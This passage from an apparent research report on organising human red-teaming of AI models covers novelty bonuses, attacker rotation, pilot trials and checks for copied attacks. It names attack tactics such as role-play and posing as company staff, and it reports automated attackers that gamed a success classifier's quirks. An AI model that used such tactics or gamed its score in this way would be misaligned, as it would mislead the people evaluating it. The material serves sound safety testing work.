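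Zhao and colleagues also checked the attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. The success rate of the attacker trained only on success dropped sharply, which suggests that it had learned the first classifier's quirks. DiveR-CT's success rate dropped less. When the researchers trained the small chatbot to refuse each attacker's successful attacks, DiveR-CT's data made it the most resistant to other sets of attacks. This is some of the more direct evidence that varied attacks are worth paying for, although the chatbot was far weaker than current models.

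A more recent automated system, by Nasr and colleagues, maintains variety through how it stores attacks instead of through its reward. It divides its archive into cells according to an attack's length and how different it is from others. Each cell keeps only its best attack, so a good attack may be discarded while a mediocre one survives because its cell has nothing better. A language model then writes variations on attacks from the archive.

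Nasr and colleagues found that this method worked better than a simpler search in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of search method matters much for success. They did not report whether this method made the attacks more varied. The equivalent for human attackers would be a prize for the best attack in each row of a coverage map, which would reward people both for entering a neglected row and for improving on the attacks already there.

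### Ways to game a novelty bonus

The main lesson from AI attackers is that they will exploit whatever the score leaves out. People can do this faster because they can read the rules. A person paid a bonus for a low similarity score could swap a novel for a documentary in a minute, much as the AI attacker trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues did.

A large bonus for new attacks makes it very tempting to submit reworded copies of old ones. In the invented example, suppose disguising an old attack takes 10 minutes and half the copies work, giving three successes an hour. A new success earns 26.7w, and a recognised copy earns the ordinary w. If reviewers mistake more than about 4% of the copies for new tactics, disguising old attacks pays better than honest work of either kind. Paying nothing for recognised copies raises that threshold only to 7.5%.

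Limiting the number of bonus claims works better than trying to make reviewers perfect. In the example, an honest attacker finds about nine new successes in a 40-hour week. If each attacker can make only ten bonus claims a week, including rejected ones, someone who submits only disguised copies would have to fool reviewers 90% of the time to earn as much. Copying would still take far less work, so the buyer should also stop paying bonuses to anyone who makes many false claims.

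Paying for novelty can also reward trivial attacks, such as getting a cooking assistant to recommend a film by a method nobody has used before. A minimum severity excludes these, but attackers may then aim just above it. Ipeirotis made this objection to quality thresholds for crowdworkers in general, since good workers have no reason to do better than the threshold requires. This may be acceptable to a company buying red-teaming. If the minimum is the level at which the company would fix the model, a moderately harmful reply from a new tactic is more useful than a very harmful one from an old tactic.

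Padding is easier to prevent. Beutel and colleagues used a length penalty that applied only above a certain length and could at most halve the reward, so unlike the $200 prize, it did not make brevity the aim.

Attackers may hoard new tactics whenever the bonus might rise. Raising it as discoveries become rarer encourages them to wait, so it is safer to change the bonus only between campaigns. Paying only the first person to report a tactic discourages hoarding, because someone else may submit it in the meantime. Logging every conversation also helps, unless attackers can practise on their own copy of the model, as they could with gpt-oss-20b.

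### Disputed judgements and unpaid work

When new attacks earn a bonus, red-teamers are paid less if reviewers decide their attacks aren't new. Nasr and colleagues found that even the automatic test of success in their contest was sometimes wrong, and they had human judges decide appeals. Judging novelty is harder than judging success, since a reviewer may not know of an earlier attack or may see a resemblance that the attacker considers superficial.

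Ipeirotis described how crowdworkers on labelling tasks reacted to their scores. One angrily accused the requester of using the scores as an excuse to reject good work, and another, who had scored 92%, wanted to know what was wrong. A red-teamer who loses $200 because reviewers consider an attack equivalent to an earlier one will also want an explanation. Reviewers should name the earlier attack and describe what the two share. If showing the earlier attack would give others something to copy, a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision could check the comparison.

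Paying only for successes raises a more basic question of fairness. In the invented example, an attacker who tries only new attacks has no success on about 14% of eight-hour days. If new attacks work just 2% of the time, about 30% of 40-hour weeks pass without a success. The buyer would pay nothing for those weeks but would still learn from them, because a long series of failed tactics is evidence that the model resists them.

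Weidinger and colleagues paid their red-teamers for their time, at rates that met local living-wage standards. They warn that rewarding quick or easily identified harms can make attacks cluster more. Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry, but a red-teamer who earns the same for ten role-play attacks as for one new idea may not bother with the new idea.

### A payment rule

A combination of a wage and a bonus deals with most of these problems:

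pay = hours × wage + sum of novelty bonuses

The wage covers all agreed time, including failed attempts. A finding qualifies for a bonus only if the reply is serious enough for the company to repair and the attack works repeatedly, for instance in at least three of ten trials. Reviewers then judge the tactic and ignore differences in subject or wording. With invented amounts, the bonuses could be:

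| Finding that meets the minimum severity | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Known tactic with new wording or a new subject | $0 |
| Second or third independent report of a new tactic | $20 |
| Known tactics combined in a way that defeats a different defence | $50 |
| New tactic, first report | $200 |

At a wage of $60 an hour plus a $200 bonus for each new tactic, a 40-hour week pays $2,400 with no discoveries and $2,800 with two. Repeated attacks earn no bonus, so even a modest one makes new attacks the better choice. The buyer pays for some unproductive hours, but can check that people are working by reading the conversation logs rather than counting successes.

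The example's nine new successes a week will include fewer than nine new tactics, and bonuses will become rarer as the campaign goes on. If nobody has earned one after two weeks, attackers may reasonably conclude that the bonus is out of reach and go back to whatever takes least effort. The buyer could then offer a smaller bonus for a well-documented attempt at an untried tactic, even if it failed. Reviewers would have to check that such attempts were serious, because a failure is easy to fake.

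The exact amounts may matter less than having the rule. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* reports randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk in which bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. On those tasks, the precise standard for earning a bonus made little difference. The experiments did not cover novelty, so a buyer should still check after the first week which bonuses people are claiming, and for what.

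## Choosing and rotating the attackers

A bonus for new tactics does little for an attacker who has run out of ideas. The buyer can replace that person or change what that person attacks. "Rotation" can mean either of these, or changing the vendor that supplies the attackers. Nobody appears to have measured how any of these changes affects the variety of human red-teamers' attacks. The closest evidence comes from bug bounties, security tests of computer networks, and interviews with red-teamers in China.

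### Four kinds of rotation

| What changes | Convergence it can break | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Personal habits, and the dominance of a few prolific authors | Shared examples, libraries and pay rules |
| The target | Repeating an attack that works on only one model | Tactics that work on many models |
| The assigned theme or tactic | Concentration on one harm or one method | Habits in whatever the assignment leaves open |
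| The vendor | A vendor's own lists, training and management | The buyer's instructions, and public collections of attacks |

New attackers may not help much if they see the same material as everyone else. Suppose 60% of attacks use role-play when attackers have seen a role-play example, and 35% do when they haven't. If the buyer replaces 10 of 40 attackers and shows the new ones the example, the share stays at 60%. If the new ones don't see it, the share falls only to about 54%, because the other 30 attackers still remember it. Leaving the example out from the start would have kept the share at 35% without replacing anyone.

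Moving attackers to a new target pushes them to try new tactics only if their old one fails there. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the simulation template worked on most of the models, so its author could have changed targets several times without a new idea. Research on AI attackers suggests a similar limit. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defending model delayed the loss of variety, but the benefit had disappeared by the 24th iteration.

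Attackers can reuse the same role-play under a new theme. A new vendor may hire some of the same freelancers, so it is worth asking how many of its attackers worked on the previous campaign.

### Newcomers and falling returns in bug bounties

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay independent security researchers for reporting flaws. The data covered rewards paid up to February 2016.

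In their model, a researcher who has found one bug in a programme has a smaller chance of finding the next:

P(k+1) = β × P(k), with β below 1

Here P(k) is the probability of finding a k-th bug. The expected payoff U(k) multiplies this by R(k), the total reward after k bugs:

U(k) = P(k) × R(k)

Maillart and colleagues then estimated how each quantity changed with k:

| | Probability of a k-th find | Total reward | Expected payoff |
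|---|---|---|---|
| Within one programme | k^−1.85 | k^1.40 | k^−0.45 |
| Across all programmes | k^−1.05 | k^1.24 | k^0.19 |

A tenth find was about 1.4% as likely as a first within one programme, and about 9% as likely across all programmes. Rewards grew with experience, but not fast enough to compensate within a single programme. Researchers therefore had reason to move to other programmes, and many apparently did. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

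Programmes with twice as many researchers received about 2.1 times as many valid bug reports. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person has a particular combination of skills and mindset, which lets them find some bugs but few more after that. They advise companies to recruit newcomers rather than work harder to keep people who have already done well.

The data do not fully support this advice. P(k) reflects how many people reached a k-th find, and people stop for many reasons. Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that 28% of researchers with one find went on to a second, while 84% of those with ten went on to an eleventh. If β were constant, these percentages would be the same. A mix of many casual visitors and a few dedicated researchers could produce this curve even if nobody ran out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours worked, which would help to tell the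 two explanations apart. Popular products may also attract more researchers and contain more bugs.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of two such groups at Google. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. The study covers 957 bugs that 487 researchers found in 2023 and 2024.

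The number of newcomers per month hardly changed after the increase, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. Veterans also contributed more of the bugs in the most sensitive systems. Reports that reviewers marked as high merit, often for exceptional quality and novelty, rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Wang and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, but it seems that many veterans still had ideas and had been looking for easier bugs. A buyer could therefore give experienced attackers harder assignments, or pay them more for such work, before replacing them.

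Contracted red-teamers paid by the hour usually stay until the contract ends, whereas bounty hunters can leave whenever they stop finding bugs. Bounty hunters also need a different bug for each payment, but a red-teamer's favourite tactic may keep working for weeks. The red-teamer's success rate could then stay the same while the attacks become less varied, so the buyer should look for a fall in new tactics rather than in successes.

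The kind of expertise matters too. Maillart and colleagues note that some researchers specialise in one company's products and others in one type of flaw. Product specialists lose much of their advantage when they change targets, while flaw specialists can reuse their methods. That reuse is efficient, but it may lead them to try the same tactic on every target.

### Rotating penetration testers

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Their clients have long debated whether to change testers regularly.

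The clearest official rule concerns financial firms. The European Union (2022) requires those that use their own staff for threat-led penetration tests, which imitate realistic attacks, to hire external testers every three tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) counts a team of internal and external testers as internal, so adding an outsider to an internal team does not meet this requirement.

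The rule seems mainly meant to keep testers independent. A passage of the law reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman allows internal testers only if the supervisor approves and there are no conflicts of interest. Alternating between internal and external testers doesn't necessarily bring in new people, since a firm could hire the same outside company every third time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* recommends choosing testers with different skills. According to the guide, one specialist in defending a network's perimeter is helpful, but a whole team of them is likely to be redundant unless the test covers nothing else. For red-teaming, this suggests selecting people who use different methods instead of simply taking those with the highest success rates.

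Industry advice on rotating vendors conflicts, and much of it comes from companies that sell security testing. Foresite's *Pros and cons of vendor rotation for security testing* reports that clients typically consider it good practice to change vendors every few years. Atredis, a testing firm, argues in *Revolving Door Pentesting* (2018) that changing every year doesn't work well and is based on the assumption that testers only try hard for new clients.

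Other vendors recommend keeping the company but changing the testers. Cobalt's *Myth Busting* takes this position, and NetSPI, according to its *Why Changing Pentesting Companies Could Be Your Best Move*, offers a completely different internal team to some clients who are required to rotate vendors. Both companies have an obvious interest in keeping their clients. But the security newsletter tl;dr sec also suggests this compromise if the vendor has enough suitable staff, because it combines a new perspective with knowledge of the client.

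These recommendations are based on experience and argument. A proper test would compare what old and new testers find in the same system, but nobody seems to have published one.

The trade publication SecurityBrief UK recommends giving new testers only essential information about earlier tests, to avoid biasing them. A newcomer who starts by reading the attack library could easily pick up the departing attacker's habits.

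### Insiders and outsiders in China

Interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest how an organisation can limit what new or external attackers contribute. The study included only two outsourced workers and did not measure how varied the attacks were, so it can illustrate these problems but not show how common they are.

One interviewee, a university researcher, thought that red-teamers become less creative when they know how their colleagues trained the model, because they look for faults along the same lines. External attackers may avoid this, but they can develop shared habits of their own. One outsourced red-teamer who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation used ChatGPT to rewrite single items into many variants, and the rest of the team adopted the method. This let a small team produce more attacks, but many were presumably variations on the same items.

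External attackers can also face pressure to hold back, so changing vendors won't produce unwelcome findings if the client discourages them. The same outsourced red-teamer's manager hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win, because this would avoid trouble later. The other outsourced red-teamer helped uncover a serious flaw in a weather-prediction system, and furious leaders ordered the team to stop the attacks.

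Lists determined much of the work that Ren and colleagues describe, and they report no quotas or piece rates. One outside expert on a government project received four to five thousand restricted terms and wrote prompts to test whether the model would repeat them. Replacing that expert would probably have changed the wording of the prompts more than what they tested.

The expert's manager also told red-teamers to use their imagination, saying engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. This might encourage new tactics, but if red-teamers skipped the documented strategies, nobody would find out whether the fixes had worked. Ren and colleagues think such pressure for novelty makes it harder to test known weaknesses thoroughly.

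Many of these teams already had plenty of newcomers. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and one red team consisted of four part-time interns. In another project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Inexperienced people may have fresh ideas, but they are not in a strong position to pursue an attack their managers dislike.

One company recruited particularly aggressive users of AI systems and placed them among its professional red-teamers. These users might bring different habits, but working with professionals could also lead them to copy the professionals' methods.

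### What rotation costs

When experienced attackers leave, the buyer loses their knowledge of how the target refuses and what reviewers accept, and replacements need time to learn it. NIST warns that inexperienced testers can damage an organisation's systems, which is a concern when the target is an AI agent with access to live accounts or files.

Vetting also takes time and leaves fewer newcomers to choose from. NIST notes that some organisations require background checks or security clearances. The European Commission wants testers for financial firms to have the highest level of skill and appropriate experience in the financial industry. The stricter these requirements are, the more likely the few people who qualify are to have similar training.

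Whether to replace an expert depends on how many new tactics they are likely to find next, rather than on their past average. Suppose an expert finds four new tactics in the first week and two in the second, and can expect to find 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in the next three. A newcomer who took over in the third week would find none that week, while learning the job, and then 1.5 and 1. Over those three weeks, the newcomer would find 2.5 new tactics and the expert 1.75.

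With two weeks left in the campaign, the expert and the newcomer would each find 1.5 new tactics, so replacing the expert brings no benefit. With three weeks left, the newcomer would find 2.5 and the expert 1.75. It is therefore better to keep people on when a campaign is short. Giving the expert a new target or tactic might also improve their results without having to train someone else.

Rotation can make workers' incomes less secure. Bounty hunters can work on several programmes at once, so they may lose little income by leaving one. Contractors who are rotated out after two weeks may have no other work arranged. The buyer can reduce this problem by agreeing on dates in advance, paying for training and vetting time, and inviting people back for later campaigns.

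Changing themes regularly can give red-teamers a break from the most disturbing material, but informal reassignment can leave some people with more of it. An interviewee told Ren and colleagues that male red-teamers who were uncomfortable with AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and that managers gradually gave all of it to women. A buyer should record who has worked on disturbing themes, share them out fairly and let people decline.

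### A schedule for 40 attackers

The following four-week schedule is an unproven design to test. It uses 40 people, 28 of whom work in any one week. Sixteen form a core that stays for all four weeks. The other 24 are newcomers who join in two groups of 12, the first for weeks 1 and 2 and the second for weeks 3 and 4. The buyer assigns people to groups at random.

| Week | Core attackers (16) | Newcomers (12 at a time) |
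|---|---|---|
| 1 | First theme, no examples | First group starts without examples |
| 2 | Second theme, a different random example for each person | Same theme, and a random half see examples |
| 3 | Third theme, with the most common tactics off limits | Second group starts without examples or access to the library |
| 4 | Fourth theme, free choice of tactic | Same theme, and a random half see examples |

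The themes could be privacy, fraud, dangerous instructions and misuse of an agent's tools. The core splits into four groups of four, which each start on a different theme and move to a new one every week. Three newcomers from each intake join each theme and stay with it for both weeks, so they have time to learn it. By the end, 22 people have worked on each theme, compared with ten if the buyer had divided the 40 attackers among the four themes.

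Core members should have clearly different methods. The buyer could identify each candidate's method in a short paid trial, ideally on a different target. Newcomers need to know from the start whether they can earn a permanent place. Maillart and colleagues warn that when Uber used its bounty programme to find people to hire, it risked discouraging researchers who did not expect a job offer.

Newcomers work separately from the core group during their first week, but they still receive a clear definition of a violation and immediate answers to questions about it.

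A cap prevents a few people from dominating the collection. In this schedule, each person can contribute at most 40 attacks a week, and no more than ten of these can use the same tactic, so nobody can fill their allowance with copies of one attack. The first attack that uses a new tactic doesn't count towards either limit. Everyone receives an hourly wage, so reaching the cap doesn't reduce basic pay. Extra attacks stay in the logs for measuring how people behaved.

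The buyer should compare the cap with how many attacks people actually write. If everyone reached the cap, each core member would contribute 3.6% of the collection. If most people wrote only 15 attacks a week, a core member who wrote 40 every week would contribute about 9%, and a lower cap would make sense.

Applying a cap only after the attacks are collected can also discard a lot of data. In Anthropic's 2022 data, keeping at most 100 attacks from each of the 50 or so most prolific workers would reduce that group's share from about 80% to 39%, but would also remove two-thirds of the collection. It is better to announce the cap before people start.

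This schedule requires less training and fewer background checks than replacing everyone each week. If each person needs eight hours of training, its 40 people need 320 hours, or about 7% of the campaign's 4,480 working hours. Replacing all 28 attackers every week would require 112 people, 72 more background checks and 896 hours of training, or 20% of the working hours.

The proportion of newcomers should depend on the work. When the work involves an unreleased model or dangerous biological information, vetting newcomers could take longer than the campaign, so it may be better to keep nearly all the existing attackers and change their targets and tactics. If a second group of newcomers independently arrives at the same few tactics as the first, the likely causes are weaknesses in the target or public sources that both groups have read, and a third group would probably add little.

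## Testing a design and judging a delivery

A buyer who introduces new examples or a new payment rule for a whole campaign finds out too late whether the change helped. A pilot that randomly assigns people to different versions gives an earlier answer. Nobody appears to have published a trial in 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned human red-teamers to different examples, feedback or pay. The small studies by Kim and colleagues and Deng and colleagues did not divide people into comparison groups.

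### The closest experiments

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to three groups. Two groups wrote questions meant to fool a language model, with a different model for each group, and the third wrote ordinary questions. Everyone worked from the same short Wikipedia passages and earned a base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. Other workers then checked about a fifth of the questions.

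Models trained on the hostile questions usually did better on other hostile questions but worse on a diverse set of other tests. The trial cannot show how much the bonus contributed, because everyone who faced a model could also earn the bonus. The trial and its pilots involved 984 workers, cost about $50,000 and took seven months.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write product pitches. Half of them had an AI assistant, and, independently of that, half could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for quality. Among people with the assistant, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. In the story experiment, which had 50 people per group instead of 100, the difference was not significant.

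Only the most original entries earned the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the other. A cleaner test of an originality bonus would change only the bonus's aim and keep everything else about the pay the same.

### A two-by-two pilot

A red-teaming pilot could likewise have four groups, with or without examples and with or without a novelty bonus. The percentages below are invented results for the share of attempts that use the example's tactic:

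| | No novelty bonus | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 35% | 30% |
| Examples | 60% | 40% |

Here the examples raise the share by 25 percentage points without a bonus, but by only 10 with one. A buyer who tested the examples without a bonus would overestimate how much copying they cause in a campaign that pays one.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the main outcome and the analysis before anyone starts.
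2. Assign people to groups at random, for instance by dividing every four who sign up among the four groups.
3. Run all the groups at the same time, against the same version of the target, with the same hourly wage and number of attacks per person.
4. Keep the groups from seeing each other's work.
5. Mix the attacks together and remove the group labels before reviewers judge them.
6. Include everyone in the analysis, and report how many people in each group quit.

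A sensible main outcome is the share of attempts that use the example's tactic, with each person counted equally. The effective number of tactics and the success rate can be secondary outcomes. Jo and Raghavan chose eleven measures of similarity in advance and looked for an overall pattern, but a buyer who has to make a decision should name just one main outcome.

A test should randomise people rather than attacks, because attackers who wrote some attacks with examples would still remember the examples while writing the rest.

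Groups tested at different times are also hard to compare. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes experiments in which people tried to break into a simulated business network. The control group took part in November and December 2024, and a group in a different condition in February and March 2025. In red-teaming, a new tactic could spread online during a gap like that and look like an effect of the treatment.

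Jo and Raghavan stopped participants from switching tabs or pasting text from elsewhere, to prevent them from using outside material. Red-teamers often need other tools, so a buyer may have to settle for separate chat channels and a record of what people consulted. If attackers already work in teams that share ideas, assigning whole teams to a group is better, but the pilot will then need many teams.

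Total pay can't be identical for everyone because the bonus is part of the experiment. The buyer can give people who aren't offered a bonus a flat payment equal to the average bonus it expects to pay. Otherwise, any difference between the groups might come from the extra money rather than the reward for novelty. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) recommends running pilots to see how people respond to different bonuses, and suggests asking participants whether the extra pay seems fair.

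*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) illustrates why attackers should not judge their own success. It compared two versions of instructions for people trying to make chatbots say something unsafe. The newer version suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead of profanity. The odds that attackers rated a reply unsafe doubled with the newer version, but the odds that later reviewers did so rose by only about 21%. The paper does not describe random assignment, so even the smaller increase may not be entirely due to the instructions.

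Reviewers will disagree less if they only decide whether an attack succeeded. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced their five-point ratings to success or failure, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.49. Different reviewers should measure the pilot's outcome and approve bonuses, because those who approve bonuses know who can earn one.

*Recipes for Safety* also found that attackers improved with practice, and that people who did more tasks had been more successful on their first one. If a bonus discourages weaker attackers and they quit, those who remain will be more skilled on average than the original group. A fixed number of attacks per person makes the groups easier to compare.

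A pilot like this may count as research on human subjects. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) argues that it clearly does when researchers randomly assign crowdworkers to learn general lessons about crowd work. A buyer who plans to publish the results should arrange an ethics review before recruiting anyone.

### Why many attacks from few people carry little information

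Attacks by the same person tend to be alike, so the tenth attack usually adds less information than the first. Statisticians have the same problem with trials that assign whole schools or medical practices to a treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

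In a red-teaming pilot, m is the number of attacks per person. The within-person correlation ρ is the proportion of the variation that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if one person's attacks are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each person's results are all identical. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the number of independent attacks that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.3, the results for 500 attacks are:

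| People | Attacks each | Design effect | Equivalent independent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 8.2 | 61 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 |

Twenty people can never provide more information than about 67 independent attacks at this correlation, however many they write.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is wide. But attacks by one person may well be more alike than the results of students in the same seminar group. With a correlation of 0.1, the 500 attacks by 20 people would count as about 147 independent ones.

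Unequal contributions make matters worse. If CV is the standard deviation of the number of attacks per person divided by the mean, the formula becomes

design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1) × mean attacks per person − 1]ρ

If five of the 20 people write 70 attacks each and the other 15 write ten each, the total is still 500, but those attacks now count as only about 31 independent ones. By the same formula, with the assumed correlation of 0.3, the nearly 39,000 attacks in Anthropic's 2022 data count as roughly 250.

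The correction also matters when every attack fails. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers need 299 approximately independent prompts to keep the risk of wrongly certifying such a model below 5%. If 500 attacks are equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the chance of seeing no harmful reply is roughly 54%.

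### How many people a pilot needs

For a comparison of two percentages, p₁ and p₂, Rutterford and colleagues' formula gives

attacks per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² × design effect

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person writes ten attacks, detecting a rise from 35% to 60% takes about 217 attacks, or 22 people, per group. The paper mentions adding one more person per group to allow for small samples, which makes 23. Having each person write 25 attacks lowers the requirement only to 21 people.

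A pilot with four groups of 23 needs 92 people, more than many campaigns employ, and 920 attacks. At 20 minutes per attack and $60 an hour, wages come to about $18,400, before bonuses and reviewing. A buyer who can't recruit that many people could test only the examples, with two groups totaling 46 people.

Even 92 people are too few to show reliably that the bonus changes the effect of the examples. In the invented results, the examples' effect is 15 points smaller with a bonus, and detecting that difference would take about 475 people. Jo and Raghavan made a similar comparison as an exploratory analysis in their experiment with 400 people, and the difference was significant on three of seven measures.

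### Margins of error for averages and for variety

The design effect applies to averages over attacks, such as the success rate or the share that use a tactic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for similar averages when test questions come in related groups. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that such margins of error can be unreliable in small samples. A simpler method is to calculate one percentage per person and compare the groups with a t-test. Rutterford and colleagues report that this test is quite robust with few clusters.

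The effective number of tactics needs a different method because it describes a whole collection of attacks, so there are no values for individual attacks to average. The analyst can reshuffle the group labels among people many times, keeping each person's attacks together, and recalculate the difference between groups each time. If only 20 of 1,000 reshuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

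To estimate a margin of error, the analyst can leave out one person at a time, as Jo and Raghavan did for their similarity measures:

standard error = √[((k − 1) ÷ k) × Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)²]

Here k is the number of people in the group, Eᵢ is the effective number of tactics without person i's attacks, and Ē is the average of the k values of Eᵢ. If removing one person's attacks changes the effective number greatly, the group's apparent variety depends heavily on that person.

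### Records to demand with a delivery

Many buyers will receive a finished collection without having run a pilot. They can still investigate why the attacks are alike if the vendor kept the right records:

| Record | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|
| Every version of the instructions, with dates | Whether the attacks changed when the wording did |
| The examples, library entries and AI suggestions each person saw | Whether people who saw a tactic used it more |
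| An anonymous code for each author | Whether a few people wrote most of the attacks |
| The time of each attempt | Who used a tactic first, and how quickly others followed |
| Pay rules, with dates and amounts | Whether repeating an attack paid well |
| Failed and abandoned attempts | Whether people tried other tactics that did not work |
| The version of the target | Whether an update changed what worked |

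The buyer should put this list in the contract, because a vendor may not be able to reconstruct the records later. The buyer should also ask whether the vendor removed duplicates or selected the best attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) found no unified protocol for reporting red-teaming results and offers a bank of questions for documenting an exercise. It also calls for disclosing the instructions.

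Anthropic's published data includes an anonymous code for each attacker, the attacker's plan and success rating, and the type and size of the target model. An outsider can therefore find the prolific attackers and their templates. But the documentation doesn't list when each attack was made, so it is hard to tell whether a template spread from one person to another.

### Signs of copying and innocent explanations

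| Sign of copying | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Several authors repeat an odd phrase or mistake from an example | The instructions required that wording |
| A tactic becomes common soon after an example appears | The target changed, or the tactic spread online at the same time |
| People who saw an example use its tactic more than others | They had a different theme, target or level of experience |
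| Most successful attacks share one tactic | The target resisted the other tactics |
| One author submits many near-identical attacks within minutes | The buyer asked for variations of a working attack |

A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared tactic. The last sign usually points to the pay rules more than to the examples. If the vendor has no records of failed attempts or exposure, the buyer may be unable to find the cause, but missing records don't prove copying.

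### An invented case

Suppose a company with a travel-booking assistant buys 600 successful attacks from a vendor that employed 30 attackers. In 390 of the attacks (65%), the attacker claims to work for the company. The company had asked for a wide range of tactics, so it asks the vendor for the full records.

According to the author codes, nobody wrote more than 40 of the attacks. The share is still 62% when every author counts equally, so a few prolific people don't account for it.

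In 1,660 of the 3,000 attempts in the vendor's logs (55%), the attacker claimed to be company staff. This tactic worked 23% of the time, compared with 16% for other tactics. The target's weakness to staff claims explains why they make up a larger share of successes than of attempts, but it probably doesn't explain why attackers chose them so often.

The instruction versions provide a better clue. On day 6, the vendor added a sample attack by someone posing as a "regional service lead". Ten attackers worked for a subcontractor that kept using the old instructions by mistake, so the buyer has a comparison group:

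| Share of attempts claiming to come from staff | Before day 6 | From day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attackers who received the sample | 25% | 80% (1,280 of 1,600) |
| 10 attackers who did not | 25% | 30% (180 of 600) |

Both groups had the same theme, pay and target, so these cannot explain why only one group changed so much. Fourteen of the people who received the sample also used the invented job title in their attacks, while none of the ten who did not receive it did. If attempts by the same person have a correlation of 0.3 and everyone contributed equally, the attempts from day 6 onwards are equivalent to only about 65 independent attempts in one group and 32 in the other. Even so, the gap of 50 percentage points between the groups has a margin of error of about 19 points.

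The buyer concludes that the sample caused most of the repetition. The subcontractor's attackers were not chosen at random, but the two groups had behaved alike before the sample arrived. If the buyer approved the new instructions, it has no good reason to withhold payment, since the attackers followed the sample they received.

The company can use some of the 390 attacks to repair the weakness and keep the rest to test the repair. It then orders a small second batch against the original version of the target, with no sample attack. Since the 20 attackers who saw the sample will remember it, the vendor assigns the work to the other ten and to ten newcomers. If about 30% of the new attempts claim to come from staff, the diagnosis was probably right, and the company can exclude that tactic from the rest of the order. If the share among the newcomers reaches 80% without the sample, the company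 should look for another cause, starting with the public collections they have read.
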